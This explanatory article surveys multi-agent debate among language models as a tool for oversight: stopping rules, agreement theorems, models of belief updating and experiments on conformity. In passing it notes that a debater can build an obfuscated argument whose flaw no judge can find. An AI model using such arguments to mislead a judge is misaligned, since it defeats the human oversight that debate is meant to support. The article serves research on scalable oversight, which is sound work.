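# Telling productive disagreement from deadlock when AI agents debate

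## What an overseer sees when AI agents argue

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several AI agents work on the same question, criticise one another's answers and, in most versions, revise their own. Each agent is a running copy of a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Some developers use debate to get better answers than one model gives alone, while others use it to help a person check work that is too long or specialised to check unaided. In both cases an overseer, who may be a person or a program, decides when the exchange ends and what happens to the result. This is hard because a discussion that is about to correct a mistake can look the same as one that has stalled.

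### Three arrangements

The most widely copied design comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers alone (round 0). In each round that follows, every agent reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. The agents usually converged on one answer. Sometimes they confidently agreed on a wrong answer, but some groups reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one.

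When the rounds are over, the overseer usually takes a majority vote, which in practice means picking the most frequent answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats a vote on the round 0 answers as a debate of zero rounds, which makes it the natural baseline for measuring any benefit from debate. Some products stop at round 0 by design. Model Council, a mode in Microsoft's Researcher tool, runs one question through several models so that the user can compare the answers.

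In debate before a judge, two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge, a person or another model who takes neither side, picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger systems. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In experiments summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that debaters with fixed sides cannot concede, so their exchange always ends in disagreement. The overseer therefore learns nothing from a lack of agreement, and needs to know whether another round would improve the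 judge's verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a variant of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a second criticises it before the judge.

The third arrangement, the writer–critic loop, has a proposer and a critic but no judge. *CriticGEC* (2026), a system for correcting Chinese grammar, uses a typical loop. The writer produces a draft, the critic diagnoses it, and the writer revises using the source text, the current draft and the critique. The loop stops when the critic returns a fixed termination message or when it reaches its maximum length. Later rounds can help because the critic may catch an error it missed earlier or the writer may have followed earlier advice only in part. Microsoft sells a version in which GPT drafts a research report and Claude reviews it, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and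 Claude*. Disagreement in such a loop consists of objections to one text, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that without a stopping criterion the writer may over-edit or switch back and forth between versions.

### Productive disagreement and deadlock

Disagreement is productive when further exchange should, on average, improve the final decision. It is a deadlock when further exchange under the same protocol should improve nothing. Because both definitions depend on what further exchange would achieve, a heated exchange can be a deadlock and a repetitive one can be productive. Changing the protocol, such as by adding a third agent or a new document, may end a deadlock between two agents.

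Before language models, researchers settled on a similar rule for anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any point and return their best answer so far. The rule is to continue as long as the expected improvement in the answer is worth the wait. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) applies this idea to a classifier that refines its own predictions, and trains a component to estimate how much error further refinement would remove. That training needs examples with known answers. An overseer facing a new question doesn't have the answer, and wouldn't need the debate if they did. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the same limitation in its formal model, where a "quality oracle" scores every solution but no agent has access to it.

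So the overseer works from proxies. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, compared five of them:

- whether a majority shares an answer
- whether all agents do
- how confident the agents say they are, on a scale of 1 to 5
- how widely the answers are spread, measured by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same one
- how a judge model scores the arguments on criteria such as factual grounding and logical structure

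No proxy did best on every task. All five use the agents' answers, stated confidence, arguments and votes, and a group can produce any of these while being wrong.

### Four traces

In an invented example, agents are asked how many days there are from 28 February to 3 March 2100. The right answer is 3, because century years not divisible by 400, such as 2100, have no 29 February. An agent that remembers only that leap years come every four years will answer 4.

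| Trace | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late persuasion | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Frozen answers | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Swapped answers | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Quick agreement | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

If the overseer stops the debate as soon as a majority shares an answer, the late-persuasion trace ends at round 0 with the answer 4, before the dissenter wins over the other two. Ruan and colleagues give a similar example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and after one exchange the majority moves to 13, the correct value. In the late-persuasion trace, requiring unanimity gives the dissenter time to persuade the others, but the same rule accepts the wrong answer in the quick-agreement trace after one round and keeps the frozen agents talking until an outside limit stops them.

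Counting answer changes fails in other cases. An overseer who continues a debate only while answers are changing would stop the late-persuasion trace after round 1, one round before the first agent changes its mind. The same overseer would let the swapping pair continue, because both agents change their answers every round. That discussion has the most answer changes in the table, but exactly one agent is right at every point.

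Late persuasion and frozen answers look the same through the end of round 1, so an overseer can't tell them apart by counting answers. Any difference at that point is in the arguments. Suppose that in the late persuasion case, the dissenter's round 1 message states the century rule for the first time, and another agent reads it in round 2 and recalculates. In the frozen case, the dissenter only repeats that 2100 is not a leap year, and the others repeat that 2100 divides by four. An overseer who reads the arguments has a reason to wait only in the late persuasion case. Reading them may not be enough, though, because a debater can build an obfuscated argument, which is so long and tangled that nobody can find its flaw.

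These patterns occur in real systems. The stopping rule in *HCP-MAD* (2026) counts both the frozen pattern, which the paper calls persistent deadlock, and the swapping pattern, which it calls answer exchange, as signs that more rounds are unnecessary. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had the models Llama-3 and Gemma-2 debate for one to five rounds and found that final accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, after one round. Llama-3 got worse in the longer debates mainly because it fell into "dead loops" that did not advance the discussion.

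### When agreement is wrong

The quick-agreement trace ends with all agents agreeing on an incorrect answer. This is not a deadlock, since no disagreement is left, but an overseer who treats agreement as success will accept the answer without checking it. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) attributes such outcomes to social reinforcement, in which agents conform to the opinions they read until the group appears highly confident in an error.

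In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical small models on hard mathematics and science questions. Debate raised consensus to as much as 90.1%, but accuracy fell below that of agents working alone. Agreement can be a better guide to accuracy. In a pilot on 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that unanimity and accuracy rose together until about round 4 and then both levelled off. An overseer could have ended those debates when agreement stopped rising and lost little accuracy.

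Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had panels of up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 conference papers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and eight models together scored papers only as well as two or three people. The models' scores moved together during rebuttal and discussion, but the shared errors remained.

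Agents can also agree wrongly because they talk mostly about what all of them already know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which four agents must reach a decision. The evidence they all share favours the wrong option, and only one or a few of them hold the facts that point to the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs after discussion, whereas a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the exception, at about 85%. Larger or newer models can therefore reach a wrong consensus too, though the newest may do so much less often.

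### Counting corrections and harmful changes

Researchers who do have the right answers can replace the proxies with a direct count. For two agents who begin with one right and one wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues name four things an agent can do in a round: keep the right answer (persistence), move from wrong to right (recovery), move from right to wrong (overthinking) or keep the wrong answer (stubbornness). Only the two kinds of movement affect accuracy. Call them corrections and harmful changes. Then

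gain from a round = share of decisions corrected − share of decisions spoiled.

The change in accuracy is the share of decisions that debate corrects minus the share it spoils by turning a right answer wrong, and it helps to report the two separately. Suppose two debate protocols each correct 6 of every 100 decisions, but the first spoils 15 and the second only 1. The first loses nine points of accuracy and the second gains five, entirely because the second spoils fewer right answers. Accuracy can also stay flat while many answers change in both directions. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy tends to fluctuate or level off as rounds are added, and says the process often merely "shuffles" opinions.

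Improving accuracy through debate also gets harder as the starting answers get better. Let *a* be the share of decisions that are right before the round, *r* the chance that the round corrects a wrong one and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. The gain in the share of right decisions is (1 − *a*)*r* − *as*. If 80% are right at the start, a round that corrects a fifth of the wrong decisions and spoils a twentieth of the right ones leaves accuracy unchanged, because it corrects four of every 100 decisions and spoils another four.

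Accuracy can be measured for individual agents or for their majority vote, and the two can differ widely. If the right answer is 3 and three agents all give it, one agent switching to 4 makes that agent wrong but leaves the vote right. If the agents start with 3, 3 and 4, the same switch makes the vote wrong. Choi and colleagues report the two measures separately. On an arithmetic test, single runs of a small Qwen model were right 81% of the time, while a majority vote among five independent runs was right 99% of the time. After two rounds of debate, the vote was right only 76% of the time. Across their seven tests, voting without debate averaged 76.9% with this model and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, though debate did slightly better on some tests, including medical questions. With a larger Qwen model, the two were nearly level.

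A vote can also discard a correct answer that one of the agents had found. In the teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied, the share of problems that at least one agent answered correctly was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that as its logic puzzles grew harder, success depended increasingly on overturning an initial majority that was wrong.

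This accounting doesn't work for questions that have no correct answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies debates on political and social opinions, where a researcher can count how often agents change position but cannot call any change a correction.

### Ending too early and ending too late

Another round is worth running if the gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right decision, exceeds the cost of the round. If a round yields five more right decisions per hundred, a right decision must be worth more than twenty times what the round costs. In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) as letting each agent revise alone, for equal or lower accuracy. Debate also adds delay, since a round normally ends only when the slowest agent has finished. On competition mathematics,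 Ruan and colleagues measured 5.8 seconds per round for the fastest of three models and 370.6 for the slowest.

A stopping rule, which decides after each round whether to continue, can therefore end a debate too early, before a correction arrives, or too late, after further rounds have stopped helping or begun to do damage. The most common rule, a fixed cap on the number of rounds, makes both errors because it is the same for every question. The groups that Ruan and colleagues ran needed 2.0 rounds on average to converge on school arithmetic and 4.1 on competition mathematics, so a cap of three would allow unnecessary rounds on the typical arithmetic problem and stop too soon on the typical competition problem. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, criticizes caps on writer–critic loops for the same reason.

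Ending a debate too early harms whoever relies on the answer, because they may act on a mistake that one of the agents might have been about to expose. Ending it too late makes the operator pay for more tokens and the user wait longer. Sometimes the answer also gets worse. In the arithmetic test of Choi and colleagues, the vote's accuracy dropped from 76% after two rounds of debate to 67% after three. Operators can see wasted rounds on an invoice, but nobody sees a missed correction unless someone later checks the decision against the truth. An operator who tunes a stopping rule by its visible costs will therefore tend to end debates too soon.

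## What mathematical models say about lasting disagreement

When two agents keep repeating conflicting answers, an overseer must guess whether more rounds would help. Mathematical models give different predictions depending on how their agents use the answers they read. Ideal reasoners can learn from a repeated opinion and eventually agree, while agents that ignore opinions far from their own never reach agreement. In a model built for AI debate, agents can change their answers in every round without becoming more likely to be right.

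### Why ideal reasoners end up agreeing

The oldest result concerns Bayesian agents. Such an agent starts with a probability for every possible state of the world (its prior). It discards the states that new information rules out, and its updated probability for a claim is its posterior. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior must have the same posterior for a claim if their posteriors are common knowledge, however their private information differs. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The version in Stanford's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* course covers any number of agents.

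The proof is by contradiction. Suppose it is common knowledge that one agent assigns the claim a probability of 0.75 and the other assigns it 0.25. Then there is a set of states that both agents know contains the true one, and in every state of that set the first agent would assign 0.75 and the second 0.25. Under the shared prior, the claim's average probability over the set would have to be both 0.75 and 0.25, which is impossible.

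Aumann did not describe how agents reach common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) models two agents who take turns announcing their posteriors, each updating on what the other just said. With finitely many possible states, they always agree after a finite number of announcements. But the paper also gives examples in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for arbitrarily many steps, then suddenly agree.

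### How repetition can carry information

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), a later paper by the same economists, contains a conversation of this kind that a reader can check by hand. The table below rescales the paper's figures to whole numbers. Each number is a count of equally likely states in which some claim is true or false. Agent A learns only which row the actual state is in, agent B learns only the column, and both know the whole table. The actual state is in row 1, column 1.

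| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 true, 9 false | – | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | 27 true | 9 false | – | – |
| Row 3 | 72 false | 216 true | – | – | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | 3 true | – | 1 false |
| Row 5 | – | 729 false | – | 2,187 true | – |

The claim is true in 27 of the 36 states in A's row, so A's probability is 3/4. It is true in 27 of the 108 states in B's column, so B's is 1/4. They speak in turn:

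1. A says 3/4. Every row gives 3/4, so B learns nothing.
2. B says 1/4. In column 4 or 5, B would have been certain, so A rules out both columns.
3. A says 3/4 again. Without columns 4 and 5, A would have been certain in row 4 or 5, so B rules out both rows.
4. B says 1/4 again. Without rows 4 and 5, column 2 holds only true states and column 3 only false ones. B would have been certain in either, so A now knows that the state is in column 1.
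5. A says 3/4 a third time. In row 3, A would now have said 0, because only false states remain there. B concludes that the state is in row 1.
6. B says 3/4, and they agree.

The first four statements look like deadlock. An overseer who stopped the debate after two identical exchanges would have left B's probability at 1/4, although both agents would have reached 3/4 by pooling everything they knew. B learned from A's repeated answer because A would have answered differently in other states.

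Agreement can be just as misleading. In another example from *Rational Dialogues*, the agents take turns saying 1/4, four times in total, and then both move to 3/4. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong has a simpler case. Two people each see one of two flips of a biased coin, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads and are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When the first announces 90%, the second moves up to 94%, because the first may have seen a different flip.

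Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that, for some prior and some division of information, any finite list of alternating opinions, however erratic, can be the start of a conversation between two ideal reasoners who go on to agree. The only exception is a list in which one agent claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately accept it. So an overseer who sees only stated probabilities short of certainty can't prove that a discussion between ideal reasoners has stalled.

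This doesn't make late agreement likely. The numbers in the table were chosen so that every row gives exactly 3/4. If they were slightly different, A's first statement would reveal the row. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such coincidences have probability zero, and that the agents almost always need only one step to reach the opinion they would have formed by pooling their information. In the LessWrong review's example, two players each roll a fair die in private and state the probability that the results match. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing. If the dice are slightly uneven, each number gives a slightly different probability, and stating it reveals the roll.

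AI agents seldom report such exact probabilities. They usually state an answer, perhaps with a confidence score from 1 to 5, so many different beliefs produce the same message. An agent whose confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 55% still gives that answer. Agents that report only answers can therefore repeat themselves while their beliefs change, and an overseer can detect some of these changes by asking for probabilities.

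Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two ideal Bayesian agents need to exchange at most on the order of 1/ε² bits to bring their probability estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much private information they have. The bound is on the order of 100 bits for agreement to within 0.1, and about four times as many for agreement to within 0.05. It holds because a Bayesian agent can't keep changing its mind by large amounts. Each change raises the expected square of its estimate by the expected square of the change, and the square of a probability can't exceed 1, so the agent can make at most about 1/ε² changes of size ε.

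### Assumptions that language models break

According to Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), people who have a common prior, update as Bayesians and have common knowledge of each other's rationality should stop disagreeing once they tell each other their beliefs. Language models do not fully meet any of these conditions.

Models from different developers learn from different data and have no common prior. Copies of one model come closer to having one. But if the copies all receive the same prompt, they have no private evidence to exchange, and their round 0 answers differ only because each copy samples its words at random.

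Bayesian updating fails because agents often disagree about reasoning rather than facts. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from its information, but two agents working on a mathematics problem have the same information and disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Finding a proof shows that a claim is true, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is false.

Geanakoplos (1989) showed that agents who process information imperfectly still cannot agree to disagree if they are "nondeluded", meaning they never rule out the true state, and their errors satisfy a technical balance condition. A language model that confidently asserts a false fact has ruled out the true state, so it fails the first condition.

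B could learn from A's third "3/4" because common knowledge of rationality let B be sure that A would have said something else in row 3. An agent reading a language model's repeated answer can't be sure of this, because the model may simply be repeating itself or giving the majority's answer instead of its own.

The LessWrong reviewer concludes that people usually can't infer what someone saw from the probability they state, so they need to share their observations and reasoning directly. AI agents in a debate normally do share their reasoning, so the agreement theorems are a reason to wait for agreement mainly when the agents have unstated evidence or arguments.

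### Agents that ignore distant opinions

Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), studied agents that are influenced only by opinions close to their own. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent adopts the average of all opinions, including its own, that lie within a fixed distance of its current opinion.

Suppose two agents hold opinions of 0.3 and 0.6, and each listens only to opinions within 0.2 of its own. The gap is 0.3, so neither ever moves. If they listened to opinions within 0.35, both would move to the average, 0.45, in one round. Larger groups can settle into several camps whose members agree with each other but are too far from the other camps to be influenced by them.

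In this model, one round without movement proves a deadlock, because the next opinions depend only on the current ones. The agents in the table could repeat themselves and still make progress, because each repetition ruled out more states. A transcript of opinions can look the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. Ideal reasoners need time or a direct exchange of evidence, while agents with bounded confidence need another agent whose opinion lies between theirs. If a third agent with an opinion of 0.45 joins the pair at 0.3 and 0.6, the outer agents move to 0.375 and 0.525 in the first round. All three are then within 0.2 of each other, and they meet at 0.45 in the second round.

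They meet there whatever the right answer is, because nothing in the model represents the truth. The model can therefore explain why camps last, but it can't show whether ending them would improve a decision.

### Movement without progress

Choi and colleagues found that voting usually did as well as debate. They explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Formally, the agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those counts and then draws an answer from them, so its overall probability of giving the right answer is still 3/5. In each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent it hears give that answer.

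Suppose this agent reads one answer from a peer whose belief in the right answer is also 0.6. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, the counts become (4, 2) and the agent's belief rises to 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, the counts become (3, 3) and the belief falls to 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the agent's starting belief.

The same holds for any counts. Let *S* be the sum of the agent's counts and *p* its belief in the right answer, so its count for the right answer is *pS*. It reads *m* answers from agents whose average belief is also *p*. On average these add *mp* to the count for the right answer, and they always add *m* to the total. So

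expected new belief = (*pS* + *mp*) / (*S* + *m*) = *p*.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down even though the gambler's expected profit is zero. A debate that behaves this way is a deadlock even if the agents change their answers in every round, because corrections and harmful changes cancel out on average.

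The result depends on the agents whose answers an agent reads having the same average belief as the agent itself. Choi and colleagues show that this condition holds when identical agents all read one another's answers, the usual setup in debate experiments, and when each agent reads only its own. It can fail when agents differ or when each reads only some of the others, but one agent's expected belief may then rise by as much as another's falls. Suppose that an agent with counts (3, 2) and one with counts (4, 1) read each other's answers. The first agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633 and the second's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove that the average expected belief stays the same in groups where every agent reads every other and all have the same total count.

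The average can change if the totals differ. An agent with counts (40, 10) also has a belief of 0.8, but reading one more answer barely changes it. When this agent is paired with the agent at (3, 2), its belief drops only to 0.796 while the other's still rises to 0.633, so the average goes up. A stubborn agent that is wrong pulls the average down in the same way. In this model, stubbornness helps the group if the stubborn agent is more often right than the others.

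The model also shows why a vote can become less accurate while the average agent's accuracy stays the same. If five agents have counts (3, 2), each is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote on their independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent then reads all five answers and updates, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 66.7%, because an unlucky set of answers misleads all five agents at once. Voting does best when errors are independent. With 101 independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right about 98% of the time.

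Voting amplifies the most common answer, even when it is wrong. If the agents start with counts (2, 3), the vote on their independent answers is right only 31.7% of the time, and a round of debate raises that to 33.3%. The improvement comes from the same shared luck that made the vote less accurate before.

Reading other agents' answers doesn't help in the model of Choi and colleagues, although a Bayesian normally benefits from evidence. Suppose an agent has no idea which of two answers is right and consults a source that is right 80% of the time. Its belief in the right answer becomes 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.68, up from 0.5. In the model, however, a peer's answer is only a random draw from a belief the agent already shares, so it adds no information about the question. An ideal reasoner who knew this would ignore the answer, but the model's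 agents count it as evidence, so their beliefs change without becoming more accurate on average.

Choi and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual agents changed little over five rounds on most tests, though a small Qwen model fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The mathematical model describes an average over many debates, so any single debate may still lead agents toward the right answer or away from it.

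### A theorem that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion. They set out to prove that debate gives the right answer more often than a majority vote on the round 0 answers. In their model, agents use one another's responses to infer a hidden "concept", meaning a way of understanding the question. In the earlier example about the year 2100, one concept might include the century rule and another leave it out. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

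- The true concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does.
- The question itself is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- Every agent gives every concept some prior probability.
- Once the concept is fixed, an agent's response depends only on that concept and the agent itself, so the responses are independent of one another.
- At least one round 0 response is a seed, meaning that it is more probable under the true concept than under any other.

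According to this argument, a seed shifts every reader's belief towards the true concept, which makes right answers more likely in the next round. Those answers contain new seeds, so average accuracy rises in every round, and the final vote is more accurate than the first. If this were correct, a debate that began with a seed could never deadlock.

Choi and colleagues model a peer's response as another draw from a belief that the agent already has, while Hu and colleagues model it as evidence about the question, with a seed being evidence for the truth. However, Hu and colleagues' theorem requires that evidence to outweigh any competing evidence, and one seed may not be enough.

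Suppose an agent considers a true concept and a false one equally likely. A seed that is twice as probable under the true concept raises its belief in that concept from 0.5 to 0.67. Four responses that are each twice as probable under the false concept then lower it to 0.11. Without the seed, it would have fallen to 0.06, so the seed helps, but the agent still ends up with less belief in the true concept than it started with. Hu and colleagues show that a round with a seed is better than one without, but this doesn't prove, as they conclude, that each round is better than the last, because the wrong responses can outweigh the seed.

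The two papers also differ about voting. Hu and colleagues assume in their proof that the initial majority vote is right at most slightly more often than the average agent, by a margin that becomes negligible in large groups. But if agents are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the vote's advantage grows with the size of the group, from 8 percentage points with five agents to about 38 with 101. So even if debate improved the average agent in every round, that agent might still be right less often than the initial vote. The assumption is reasonable for questions that most agents get wrong, since voting then does worse than the average agent. Those are also the questions on which a single seed is most likely to be outnumbered.

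In Hu and colleagues' seven-agent experiments, debate beat voting on all six benchmarks with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, debate scored 74.0% on a set of questions about sports, while voting scored 81.8%. The theorem allows no such exceptions, so this result is inconsistent with it unless one of its assumptions failed.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, accept both theorems and apply them to different situations. They say debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric, and corrective when something breaks the symmetry, such as a correct or highly informative response. But having a right answer in the group can't be enough to make debate corrective. In the model of Choi and colleagues, at least one of five agents with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer is right in 99% of debates, yet the average belief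 doesn't rise. For debate to be corrective, right answers have to influence the agents that read them more than an equal number of wrong answers would.

Yoa and colleagues use the distinction to decide when to start a debate. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults another agent only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure. They prove a minimum gain in accuracy over the leader working alone. For example, accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points if the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, the agents it consults supply a seed half the time, and a seed makes a right answer 20 points more likely. This proof, too, assumes that a seed helps. It also assumes that consulting an agent without one does no harm on average.

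### What gives debate a direction

Two papers from January 2026 start from the model of Choi and colleagues and change how agents update. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and agents reading the answers give more weight to confident ones. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right.

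The earlier example shows why. An agent with counts (3, 2) reads one answer from a peer with the same belief of 0.6. Suppose the peer is more confident when it is right, so a right answer adds 1.5 to the agent's counts and a wrong one adds only 0.5. A right answer then raises the agent's belief to 0.692, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.545. Since the peer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the agent's average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.634, so the agent can expect to gain. If the weights are reversed because the peer is more confident when it is wrong, the average drops to 0.566.

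If every answer counts as 1.5, the average is again 0.6. In this model, agents that are always overconfident therefore do no harm on average, but their confidence doesn't help either. An overseer needs to know whether the agents are more confident when they are right, and can't tell this from a group that always reports 9 out of 10.

Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agents in training for right answers and for confidence that matched whether they were right. They also started each debate with five answers, chosen from ten samples to differ as much as possible. With both changes, a small Qwen model scored 61.9% on formal logic, against 54.8% for a majority vote. To test how much the confidence scores contributed, they also trained agents to pick the best answer without any reward for confidence. On graduate-level science questions,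 Llama scored 35.0% with this training and 35.2% with the confidence reward included. Much of the benefit there may have come from practice at weighing other agents' answers.

Varied starting answers make it more likely that at least one agent begins with the right answer, but they don't affect the direction of the debate. For Llama, at least one agent began with the right answer 90% of the time, up from 74%. Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing varied answers can't hurt, but their proof assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed. Suppose the right answer is 3, and ten sampled answers include seven 3s and one each of 4, 5 and 6. Choosing five for variety leaves two right answers, while choosing five at random leaves 3.5 on average. If the debate itself favors neither right nor wrong answers, choosing for variety loses part of the group's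 initial advantage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call private critique. After reading the discussion, each agent judges the arguments for itself and adds its own counts to those from its peers' answers. Debate gains a direction if this critique gives the right answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does. For one round,

expected gain = (critique's count for the right answer − its total count × *p*) / (agent's total count after the round).

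Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) reads one answer and adds a critique with a total count of 1, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. Its belief in the right answer rises by an expected (0.8 − 0.6) / 7, or about 0.03. If only 0.6 goes to the right answer, the agent has restated its existing belief and the expected gain is zero. If only 0.4 goes to it, because a bad argument sounds persuasive, the expected belief falls by about 0.03.

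A dissenter who explains the century rule late in a debate can change the expected result only if the other agents recognise that the explanation is correct, rather than just counting how many agents gave each answer. To teach this skill, Liu and colleagues showed models pairs of their own solutions to mathematics problems, often with different answers, and rewarded them for reaching the right answer. This improved both the models' debates and the answers they gave when working alone.

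On questions with known answers, an operator can check for such a direction by seeing whether corrections outnumber harmful changes.

In the model of Liu and colleagues, progress slows even when the debate favours the truth. Counts build up with every round, so the same critique moves the agent less each time. If the critique keeps a constant advantage of 0.2, the expected gains in the example are 0.029, 0.022 and 0.018 in the first three rounds. The guaranteed total gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

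As the debate continues, voting helps less, because agents that read the same discussion start to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues measure this with an effective number of agents, *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the actual number and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Accuracy can therefore rise in the first rounds, while critique corrects mistakes, and fall later as the agents share more of the same mistakes.

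## Experiments on why agents change their answers

An agent that changes its answer after reading the other agents' messages may have found their arguments convincing, followed the larger group, or changed only because it was asked again. Experimenters can separate these causes by running the same agent with and without those messages.

### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and the rating of chatbot replies. The table shows average accuracy in percent for groups of five identical agents. In the debates, every agent read every other agent's responses.

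| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

With Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. With Llama, voting led on those five tests too, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

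Both models are small. Choi and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on only two of the tests, and voting scored about 0.3 points higher than two rounds of debate on each. They also tested mixed groups, made up of copies of the small Qwen model playing different roles, such as mathematician, lawyer or programmer. In these groups, voting beat two rounds of debate by 93.7% to 80.3% on school mathematics, but debate won by 84.2% to 82.4% on medicine. Because the copies share the same training, these results are weak evidence about groups of models from different developers.

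To measure how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any agent that answered correctly. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%. They also tried a version that needs no answer key, freezing agents that agreed with the previous round's majority. Debate then averaged about 76% after two rounds, close to the accuracy of voting without debate.

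Final scores can't show whether an agent gave up a right answer because of something it read. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the same agent the question again without showing it anything new.

### Changes that need no peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this control on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Five copies answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the experiment followed their 5,200 answers to the 1,040 that had complete records.

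Each agent then answered again in three separate calls. Every call included the agent's round 0 answer and the same request to reconsider the question. One call added nothing else, another added the four peers' answers, and the third added the peers' answers and reasoning. Because all three calls started from the same round 0 answer, Hao and colleagues could compare how the same agent responded in each condition.

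Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.8% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes in the answers-only condition, 1,342 (55%) were cases where the same agent also changed its answer when reconsidering alone. Without the reconsider-alone control, an observer might credit the peers with all 2,436 changes.

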